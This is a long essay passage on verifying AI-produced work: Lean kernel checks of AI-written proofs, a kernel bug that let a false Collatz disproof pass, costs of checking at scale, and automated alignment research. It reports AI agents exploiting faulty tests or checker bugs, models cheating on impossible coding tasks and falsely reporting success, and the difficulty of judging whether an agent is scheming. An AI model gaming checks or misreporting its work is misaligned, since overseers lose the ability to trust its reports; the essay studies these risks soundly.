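Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the Fermat code. He put it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of his computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. His machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough.

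Even code that compiles may not prove what it appears to. An author can add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, or redefine a familiar term so that the last line only looks like the famous theorem. Nobody would spot this by reading 13 million lines. To catch it, someone can write the intended statement in a short separate file that uses only trusted definitions. A tool called comparator then tests whether the large body of code proves exactly that statement. The Lean Language Reference recommends this for any proof that might be malicious, including all AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed.

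The largest test of these methods came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is a claim about where a certain function can equal zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof by going through Buzzard's questions.

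| Question | How the community answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | Mathlib already contained it, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file that imports only Mathlib |
| Does it exploit a kernel bug? | The exported proof passed the official kernel and several other checkers |

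The exported proof is inert data, so malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't interfere with the last check. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems rely on. He also published his scripts so that anyone could repeat the check.

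By comparison, Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, recalls that Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of that theorem took months of painstaking work to verify, and that the first version, from 1993, contained an error. A proof's length matters very little when a kernel checks it, provided the computer has enough memory. The Riemann proof was quick to certify because its statement is short and familiar. In that respect it was easier to check than the classification of finite simple groups.

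### A false proof that passed

A kernel is software, so it can have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was invalid.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) traces the bug to the kernel's handling of nested types, such as a tree whose branches are stored as a list of smaller trees. A type can have a parameter that none of its parts use. The kernel dropped these unused parameters while processing a nested type, so it never checked them. The proof put an invalid expression there, which let it derive a contradiction. In standard logic, a contradiction implies every statement, including that the Collatz conjecture is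 false. Lean's ordinary interface would have caught the invalid expression, but the proof bypassed that interface by sending the definition straight to the kernel.

On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later.

The false proof had also passed a version of nanoda, an independent checker. Nanoda had a different bug, which its developer had fixed a week before the report about Lean, but Kumar had used an older copy. That copy accepted the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

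Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing whole proofs for a second check to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. He also thinks that Lean puts too much into its kernel, which leaves more room for bugs.

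De Moura gave part of an answer two days later, when he reported that an OpenAI model specialising in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. This shows that the two programs often fail in different places, which makes a second checker useful. The mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs, though, so they don't show a second checker stopping a false proof in ordinary use. AI checkers reading the same proof, however, tend to miss the same flaws.

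Lean's developers then set out to prove that a checker was correct. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Con-leche comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, as long as the set theory behind it is consistent. Since October 2026, users have been able to recheck a project with a single command that runs the official kernel and four others, including con-leche.

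The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in the kernel could hide a bug in con-leche. A false theorem would then still have to get past both of them, as well as the other checkers. The proof covers con-leche's source code but not the compiler that turns it into a running program. To guard against compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. The compilers for the two languages are very unlikely to have the same bug.

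AI agents have exploited faulty tests, so they might also exploit a kernel bug rather than prove a hard theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not seen this happen by December 2026, except when someone had explicitly asked an agent to try. But he confirms that AI models have become very good at finding bugs in Lean's checkers, so the risk remains.

### Proofs about programs

The same approach works for software. A specification states what a program should do. A proof shows that the program does it on every input the specification covers, while tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try.

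The guarantee can still be narrower than the word "verified" suggests. For example, a proof might show that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That would rule out a common source of security holes across far more inputs than anyone could test. But the program could still return a wrong answer, or crash with a memory error on a larger input.

Writing the right specification can be hard. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a proof assistant would accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. Even then, the slow sorting program that Yu and colleagues describe would satisfy it, because the specification doesn't cover speed.

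### Proving that two programs behave alike

For some tasks, an existing program can serve as the specification. When a model rewrites code to make it faster, for example, the new version should behave exactly like the old one. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tested whether models could prove that two programs behave the same. The researchers gave five models 200 pairs of equivalent programs, written in two small programming languages that the researchers had designed to look unfamiliar.

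One of their examples shows why an ordinary explanation isn't enough. Two programs process a row of pixels and must reset the variables x and y to 0 for each pixel. The original does this at the end of a pixel, and the faster version does it at the start of the next. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly concluded that the programs were equivalent, but its argument included the false claim that x and y always have the same values in both programs at the top of the main loop. In a run with two pixels, the original has x = 0 and y = 0 at the start of the second pixel, while the faster version still has x = 5 and y = 0. GPT-6.1 Sol also gave the right verdict, but never worked out how the two programs compare between the resets. A reader would have to reconstruct most of the proof to find either problem.

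The researchers therefore asked for proofs in a structured format. The model divides the two programs into matching fragments and states, for each pair, what must be true before the fragments run and what will be true afterwards. Software then checks each claim, and separately checks that the claims together form a proof about the whole programs. If the proof includes Opus's false claim about x and y, the check fails at that claim.

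Without feedback, 56.4% of the models' proofs passed. When the models received feedback from the software on which check had failed and could revise their proofs, 80% passed. Every model improved. GPT-6 Luna went from 40.5% to 73.5%, and the two strongest models ended above 97%.

Repeated attempts are usually a reason for suspicion, because a model that keeps revising until a person or a process reward model approves may have found only an argument that seems right. A sound proof checker rejects an invalid proof however many times the model rewrites it, so its feedback can only help the model find a valid one. But more attempts also give the model more chances to run into bugs in the checker or mistakes in the specification.

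Verdicts alone would have been a poor guide to these abilities, because every pair in the test was equivalent and a model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100%. Qwen3.8-27B correctly predicted both programs' outputs for over 90% of pairs without running them, but it produced the fewest accepted proofs. When the models checked their own claims, they accepted 27 of the 411 that the software refuted.

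An accepted proof doesn't show how much of the argument came from the model. The format lets a model leave a claim as an assumption, which can then be confirmed by a solver, a program that automatically settles certain logical formulas. On 146 tasks where both GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna produced accepted proofs, such assumptions covered 6.6% of the program code for Sol and 76.6% for Luna. This difference matters when judging whether Luna can reason about programs.

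### Proofs that nobody has read

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected to program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), long before AI could write the proofs. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading the proof, explaining it to colleagues and using the result in their own work. They thought that formal proofs about programs couldn't be trusted in the same way, because such proofs are too long and tedious for anyone to go through this process.

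The Riemann proof fits their description of an unreadable proof. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) estimates that just reading its 17 million lines at an ordinary pace would take one person more than 13 working years. Alpöge first said that a version in ordinary mathematical language ran to more than 250,000 pages. He later called that number a joke, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at 60,000 pages. *Claude攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that some people took his apology as an admission that the proof was wrong, and that he then explained he was apologizing only for the messy code.

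Yet mathematicians came to trust the result through something like a social process. Dozens of people compiled the code, compared the statements and ran checkers written by different programmers. They scrutinised the statement and the checking software themselves, and had computers check the proof. DeMillo and colleagues were right that nobody would read such a proof, but people can now be confident that it is correct without reading it.

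In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be intelligible and that mathematicians should be able to share it. Their objection applies even if the result is correct. Mathematicians value proof because it gives them a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anybody's word. In practice they trust one another's results, but in principle any of them could follow the argument alone. Benjamin Friedman makes a similar objection in *Proofs and Prompts*. He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows them until he has studied them and convinced himself.

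Part of this objection seems too strong. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks on the Riemann proof, so people can believe it without taking Anthropic's word for it. Hardly anyone who believes Fermat's Last Theorem has followed Wiles's argument either. But someone who reruns the checks learns that the theorem is true without learning why. According to Cutts, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg said a year before the Riemann proof appeared that he wouldn't regard a huge Lean proof of the hypothesis as a proof, because it would bring no understanding.

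Hales instead values mathematics for being consistent and reliable enough for science and civilisation to depend on. An engineer or cryptographer who uses a theorem needs it to be true, but doesn't need the insight behind it. The same is true of many mathematicians. Hundreds of results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and the new proof removes that condition even if nobody understands the proof.

Being readable doesn't make a proof correct, either. On the day Alpöge released his code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of another proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that readers using AI models found problems in Masullo's draft within hours.

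Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate whether a proof is correct from whether anyone understands it. A kernel checks correctness about as well as any known method, but it doesn't test understanding. The Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) explains that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem follows a 1995 account of the human argument. The formal proof's 13 million lines therefore confirmed something that specialists had understood for decades. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians have a certified proof but still have to extract its ideas.

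A certified proof may be a good place to start, because a computer can check whether a rewrite has broken it. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000. The statements were identical, and Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted the new version. Rubinstein is also writing a guide to the argument with the help of three AI systems. In late November it was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove outright. No kernel checks the guide, so readers will have to look for mistakes themselves.

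## What checking costs at scale

Dozens of people compiled the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026, and several checking programs accepted it. That effort was reasonable for one famous theorem, but a company whose AI system produces 10,000 answers a week can't give each of them as much attention. It has to decide how much checking to pay for, and the check with the lowest price can cost more overall because missed errors and false alarms also cost money.

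### The cost per output

Let c be the price of checking one output, L the loss from a flawed output that gets through, and A the cost of a false alarm, such as the time someone spends redoing sound work. As before, e is the share of outputs that are flawed, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The expected cost per output is

c + e(1 − h)L + (1 − e)fA

With no check, the cost is eL. The formula leaves out the cost of repairing the flaws a checker finds, and it treats all missed errors as equally bad.

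The illustrative inputs below are for a batch of 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are flawed. The rates for people are close to those of the volunteers who graded the VAIR solutions, and the AI checker's rates are close to those of one model, DeepSeek-V3, on university-level proofs.

| Method | Price | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything | $20 per output | 75% | 15% |
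| AI checker reads everything | $0.05 per output | 60% | 12% |
| AI checker refers flagged outputs to people | $0.05 per output, plus $20 per referral | 45% | 1.8% |
| Automatic tests | $200 for each of 100 tasks, plus $0.01 per output | 70% | 2% |

When the AI checker refers outputs to people, a flaw is caught only if both the checker and the human reviewer notice it. If their mistakes are independent, they catch 0.60 × 0.75 = 45% of flaws. The row for automatic tests assumes the outputs are 100 attempts at each of 100 programming tasks.

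| Total cost in thousands of dollars | L = $100, A = $20 | L = $1,000, A = $20 | L = $10,000, A = $20 | L = $1,000, A = $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| People read everything | 252 | 477 | 2,727 | 1,125 |
| AI checker reads everything | 62 | 422 | 4,022 | 941 |
| AI checker refers flagged outputs to people | 92 | 587 | 5,537 | 665 |
| Automatic tests | 54 | 324 | 3,024 | 410 |

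The ranking of the four methods depends most on the loss from each missed error. At $100 per error, having people read everything costs two and a half times as much as not checking at all. Above about $4,070 per error, having people read everything is the cheapest method, because they miss 250 flaws, compared with 300 for the tests.

Testing compares well on cost only because each set of tests checks 100 outputs. If each of the 10,000 outputs needed its own $200 set, writing the tests would cost $2 million, and testing would be the most expensive option when a missed error costs $1,000.

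Having people review flagged outputs beats using the AI checker alone only when false alarms are expensive. The review reduces false alarms from 1,080 to 162, but nobody looks at the 400 flawed outputs that the AI checker accepted. If missed errors are the main worry, people should read the accepted outputs instead. They would read 8,320 outputs rather than 1,680, but the combined hit rate would be 90%. With a loss of $10,000 per missed error and $20 per false alarm, the total cost would be about $1.2 million, less than half the cost of having people read everything. The saving would be smaller if people and the AI checker tended to miss the same flaws.

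### What expert grading costs

*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) measured the work of expert graders and how far AI graders depart from their verdicts. Five AI models wrote proofs for 272 problems at late undergraduate or early graduate level. Forty-eight experts, all with at least some doctoral-level training, graded more than 1,300 proofs. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

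Checking the proofs took over 1,000 hours, or roughly 45 minutes per proof. At that rate, checking 10,000 proofs would take 7,500 hours, nearly four years of full-time work for one person. Even judging a single criticism of a scientific paper took about nine and a half minutes in the study of AI reviewers for *Nature* and related journals.

Seven AI models graded the same proofs, and the table shows the results for three of the models. A proof counts as sound if the experts gave it at least 0.9 out of 1. The false-alarm rates for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick are calculated from the other figures.

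| Grader | Proofs passed | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 60.4% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 62.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 25.2% | about 2% |

DeepSeek-V3 passed nearly the same share of proofs as the experts, but it often disagreed with them about which ones to pass. It accepted almost 40% of the flawed proofs and rejected enough sound ones to offset most of these in the total. A company that compared only the overall pass rates would greatly overestimate the model's accuracy.

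The errors also varied by subject. Several models were too generous in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct something new. In complex analysis, some were harsher than the experts, who accepted proofs that skipped routine steps. More specific grading instructions made little difference for GPT-5.2 Pro, whose scores correlated at 0.69 with the experts' under general instructions and 0.67 under stricter ones. These are older models, and the VAIR results suggest that the best newer ones catch more flaws.

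### Cheaper AI judges

Many AI checks are already so cheap that the price hardly matters. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave AI judges 200 olympiad proofs that people had graded and a reference solution to each problem. The judges had to decide whether each proof deserved at least 6 points out of 7.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Price per proof |
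|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | $0.0016 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | $0.0035 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | $0.162 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 84.0% | $0.035 |
| Fail every proof | 71.5% | $0 |

At these prices, grading 10,000 proofs would cost $16 with GPT-OSS-120B and $1,620 with Claude Opus 4.7. The differences in agreement are too small to rank the judges. GPT-OSS-120B's 87.5% was also the best of its four runs, which averaged 85.1%. Still, the two cheap models did about as well as the expensive ones at 1% to 10% of the price.

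The reference solution probably explains much of this. When Naik and colleagues had models judge olympiad proofs without one, the smaller models did worse than the leading commercial ones. Without a reference to compare the proof against, a judge has to work out for itself whether the proof is right.

Grayzel also combined three cheap judges on a larger set of 1,000 proofs. Rejecting a proof unless at least two judges passed it caught about 84% of the proofs that people had failed, but also rejected 9% of those that people had passed. Requiring all three judges to pass it raised these rates to 93% and 22%. Even then, people had failed about one in seven of the accepted proofs.

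About two thirds of these proofs were flawed, so by the cost formula, the stricter rule is worthwhile if a missed error costs at least three quarters as much as a false alarm. If only 5% were flawed and the rates stayed the same, a missed error would have to cost about 27 times as much as a false alarm. A rule that suits a weak model's proofs may therefore be wasteful for a strong model's.

### The price of code review and formal proof

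Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours reviewing code, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026). If a developer costs an employer $150,000 a year, for example, code review accounts for $15,000 to $22,500 of that.

AI-written code may take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. But *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found no extra rounds at one software company after adjusting for the author, the month and the size of the change. Reviewers there did write about 9% more comments on AI-written changes, which took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance.

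Formal proofs have become affordable for individual researchers. In *EconCSLib*, Garg (2026) had AI agents translate papers in economics and computer science into Lean. The first 13 papers, plus unfinished work on about five more, would have cost $16,416 at OpenAI's usage prices, or between $900 and $1,260 per paper. The actual bill was much lower because a subscription covered the work. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about $5 per proof for problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. That job was easier because someone else had already written the formal statements.

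These figures leave out most of the human work of confirming that the formal statements match the original ones. Garg says that people have done this only sparsely for his library, and that most intended users won't know enough Lean to do it.

*Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong without that step. The system translated 20 papers on mathematical optimisation, and Lean accepted every proof. Four experts compared the formal statements with the papers, two to each paper. Their counts for the individual papers add up to 24 unfaithful statements out of 497, or 4.8%. *Paper2Lean*'s own total, 21 out of 494, seems to use the number of files instead of the number of statements. After repeatedly failing to prove a statement, the system could add assumptions, and it sometimes assumed key facts that it should have proved.

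### Paying once or every time

Someone who writes tests for a program can run them on every later version for almost nothing, but a reader has to be paid for each reading. If a test suite costs F to write and v per run, its average price over n outputs is

F/n + v

At the illustrative prices of $200 once for a set of tests and $20 for each reading, testing is cheaper from the eleventh output onwards. Answer keys, specifications and the 800,000 step labels in PRM800K are also mostly one-time costs. So are shared libraries of formal definitions, which is why Garg expects later papers to cost less than the first ones.

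A faulty test also repeats the same mistake every time it is reused, whereas a tired reader may miss a flaw in one output and catch it in the next. A check that will run 10,000 times is therefore worth much more effort to get right. Gull and colleagues, for example, put their 150 problem templates through six rounds of expert review. Tests can also become unreliable, for instance when a model finds the answers online, and someone then has to pay for new tests.

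In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Ma (2026) proposes shifting more of the work of checking scientific papers to authors. Every reviewer now has to work out which evidence supports which claim and what the argument assumes. Ma wants authors to publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram linking each claim to its evidence and assumptions. The author would do this once, saving every later reader time. The idea is plausible, but Ma offers only a prototype and doesn't measure the time saved. The experiments by Schröppel and by Lim and colleagues are a reason for caution, since formats that people preferred didn't help them find more errors.

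### Checking a random sample

Reading a few hundred outputs can reveal a lot about a batch of 10,000, provided that the reader picks them at random. By the same reasoning as for repeated tests of one method, if a share p of the batch is flawed, n random checks find nothing with a probability of about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n

After n checks with no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The limit rises to about 4.7/n if the auditor finds one error and about 6.3/n if the auditor finds two.

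| Random checks with no errors | Error rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the batch, unless the sample is a large part of it. At $20 each, 300 checks cost $6,000 whether the batch contains 10,000 outputs or 10 million, while reading all 10,000 would cost $200,000. The company can use an audit to decide whether the batch is good enough to use, but any flaws in the outputs nobody read will remain. As in the example of the dam, ruling out a very rare failure this way would take far too many checks.

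The rule of three assumes that the auditor notices every flaw in the sample. If the auditor catches only a fraction h of flaws, the upper limit on the error rate after n clean checks becomes 3/(nh), so 300 clean checks by an auditor who catches 60% of flaws only show that the error rate is below about 1.7%. Reading more outputs won't help if reading alone can't reveal the flaws. It makes sense to check each audited output much more thoroughly than would be possible for every output, for example by having two experts redo the work.

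Auditors also have to spread the sample across the batch. The 24 unfaithful statements that Bai and colleagues found were in only seven of the 20 papers. An auditor who read three randomly chosen papers from start to finish, about 75 statements, would have had a 25% chance of finding no errors. Drawing 75 statements at random from all 20 papers would have reduced that chance to about 2%.

A company can use the same method to test an AI checker. In the illustrative batch, the checker accepts 8,320 outputs, of which 400 (4.8%) are flawed. Careful experts who audited 300 of the accepted outputs would find about 14 flawed ones, enough to see that the checker misses many of them.

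### When output grows faster than review

A study by He and colleagues covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of accepted pull requests per engineer using AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

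| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

Code quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to fix bugs soon after an AI-written change. These measures are coarse and can miss security holes and hard-to-maintain code. The data also come from a single company that was unusually keen on AI.

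AI-written code in public projects often gets no visible human review, though this may be improving. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no sign of human review for 84% of AI-written pull requests in popular projects, although people may have looked at some without leaving a comment. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, among projects that received pull requests from AI agents, the share that accepted all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026.

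Scientific journals are also receiving more submissions. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, cites a rise at the publisher Elsevier from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025. In one large submission system, reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, but the number of invitations more than doubled over that period, so they accepted at least as many as before. At six ecology and evolution journals, the share of invitations that led to a completed review had already fallen from 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015, long before AI could write papers.

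For scientists who use AI, part of the burden of checking falls on experiments. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science*, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of that time checking AI outputs. These figures are the scientists' own estimates, and the survey recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

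Usage records give only a rough idea of how much scientists check AI output. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that 1,819 scientists using ChatGPT followed up on its output after about a third of their requests. But a follow-up may ask for clarification or a revision instead of a check, and the records don't show when a scientist looks something up elsewhere.

### Models of overloaded review

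Several researchers have mathematically modeled what might happen if this continues. Their results follow from the models' assumptions, and nobody has yet fitted the models to data on AI and peer review.

In Achim's model, researchers know how good their own work is, but the journal editor sees only its scope, or how ambitious and extensive it looks. Work of wide scope used to be hard to produce, which discouraged weaker researchers from imitating stronger ones. When AI makes it easy, the editor has to demand even more scope to tell strong researchers from weak ones, and reviewers have to spend time checking all of it. More of their attention goes to weak papers, so reviewing becomes less worthwhile and people volunteer less time for it. Past a certain point, making work easier to produce can no longer increase the amount of verified knowledge and may reduce it, even if the editor makes the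 best possible decisions.

This result depends on the editor being unable to see each paper's quality directly. If the editor could, making papers easier to produce would never reduce verified knowledge. Better checking tools would also help, by saving time and making reviewers more willing to take part.

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model what happens when reviewers can check only some of the papers they score. If reviewers have time to check 1,000 papers and receive 4,000, they check a share q = 25% and judge the rest by appearances. The correlation between a paper's score and its true value is then

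1/√(1 + (1 − q)²r)

where r compares the noise in judgements by appearance with the real variation in quality. If the two are equal, r = 1 and the correlation is 0.80. This formula treats every score as a blend of checking and guessing. If reviewers fully check some papers and guess at the others, as the model's description suggests, (1 − q) should not be squared and the correlation is 0.76. In either version, it can't fall below 0.71 while r = 1, so overload alone doesn't make scores worthless. The "collapse" in the title comes from authors' reactions: when few papers get a real check, making a paper look good can pay better than making it right.

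The paper's practical advice doesn't depend much on the exact formula. An AI system trained to predict reviewers' scores produces more scores without any more checking, and it may learn the superficial signs that reviewers rely on when short of time. You et al. therefore want developers to build systems that test claims, for example by running a paper's code, and leave evidence that people can inspect.

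Hiring more reviewers may only delay a backlog. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) calculates that if reviewing work grows by 30% a year and capacity would otherwise stay fixed, doubling capacity delays the backlog by 2.6 years. Naito proposes limiting how much work people can submit for review. But the conclusion that hiring only delays a backlog assumes that the workload grows exponentially while capacity grows more slowly. If AI raised reviewing capacity as fast as it raised output, reviewers would not fall behind.

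### Whether AI makes checking cheaper too

*The End of Code Review* argues that the few extra bugs people find no longer justify the cost of having them review code. Some of the evidence supports this. AI judges can grade an olympiad proof for a fraction of a cent, Lean translations of whole papers cost about as much as a few days of a specialist's time, and the company that He and colleagues studied moved much of its reviewing to AI without an obvious drop in quality. The paper also describes AI reviews as deterministic, which is wrong for the judges that Grayzel tested, since the agreement rates of single cheap judges typically varied by about two percentage points from run to run.

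A low price per check does little to reduce the cost of missed errors. In the illustrative batch, the AI checker costs $500 in total, so making it free would save $500. Raising its hit rate from 60% to 80% would save $200,000 if each missed error costs $1,000. Whether AI checkers should replace people therefore depends mainly on their hit rates. These are still lowest for flawed reasoning that reaches a right answer and for problems without a reference solution, which is where people would most like help.

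A missed error can also do more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) uses the term "verification debt" for checking that researchers postpone while building on the unchecked result. An error that would take an hour to fix today may take much longer once ten later results depend on it. AI checks that take little effort can help even if they miss many errors, because researchers can run them straight away.

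Naito rightly objects that an AI checker makes mistakes too, so someone has to verify the checker. But people don't have to repeat every check. A few hundred careful audits can establish how often the checker is wrong, and the number needed doesn't grow with the number of outputs. Naito's objection is stronger when someone is accountable for each decision. If an AI checker wrongly passes 1% of patent applications, an audit can confirm that rate, but an examiner still won't know whether a particular application was wrongly passed.

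## Tasks without a checkable outcome

Auditing an AI checker works only if the auditors can tell which outputs are flawed, and for some kinds of work nobody can. If a government raises its retirement age on an AI system's advice, it will never see what would have happened otherwise. The outcome of a forecast about 2060 will come too late to help. Philosophy and other conceptual research may have no outcome to check. Checking the steps doesn't solve the problem, because many of them are judgements too, such as how much weight a historical comparison deserves.

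Researchers have studied this problem most fully for AI safety research that AI systems carry out themselves.

### Good papers and a wrong conclusion

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. A crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, has clear criteria for success, and a fuzzy task doesn't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Few people could define a bus precisely, but almost anyone can say whether a photograph contains one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which people's judgement is systematically flawed.

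In one possible plan, each generation of AI agents researches the safety of the next. The research ends in an estimate of the probability that the new agent isn't scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. Developers can't safely test this by giving the agent a chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Somebody then has to judge what that evidence implies about the new agent.

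Even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone, training on human approval won't remove mistakes that reviewers consistently overlook, so the remaining errors will be concentrated where reviewers are least likely to notice them. AI agents may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might reveal a test's purpose to the model taking it by naming a file "scheming_test.py", which a human researcher would be unlikely to do.

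Human research has systematic errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether, and they abandoned the idea only after experiments and a better theory forced them to. They could correct the error because they could keep testing and revising their ideas. But a developer who wrongly concludes that an AI system is safe might deploy it before anyone discovers the mistake.

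There is limited evidence that models already present bad work as finished when nobody can check the outcome. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. These results show that models sometimes present bad work as finished, but the testers could catch it because they knew the tasks were impossible.

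People can draw the wrong conclusion from several papers together, even if each paper is right about its own results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that an agent isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be misleading.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of scheming before anyone does any research. Each paper relies on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. If the assumption is true, a scheming agent is half as likely as a safe one to produce a favourable result. If it is false, both are equally likely to produce one. A single favourable paper therefore multiplies the odds of scheming by 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. After n favourable papers, the odds of scheming are

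0.55ⁿ if each paper relies on a separate assumption

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ if they all rely on the same one

| Favourable papers | Chance of scheming, separate assumptions | Chance of scheming, one shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0006% | 9.1% |

Each paper is equally strong in both columns. But someone who treats the ten papers as independent will put the risk at 0.25% when it is 9.2%. Ten more papers of the same kind would barely reduce the risk, while one paper that relied on a different assumption would reduce it to 5.3%.

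The same problem limits panels of AI judges, which tend to miss the same flaws. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three scored 89.61%, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge. Researchers can measure this overlap in errors when they have an answer key, but they can't measure it directly for ten papers about an agent that doesn't exist yet. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the links between papers will be unknown.

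### Judging the work and judging its source

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Alignment research is research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines a piece of work, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. For example, a physicist can judge a string theory textbook by working through its claims, while someone else might look at the authors' reputations and the peer review. Carlsmith therefore uses "process" differently from Ought, which argues for supervising the steps of a task.

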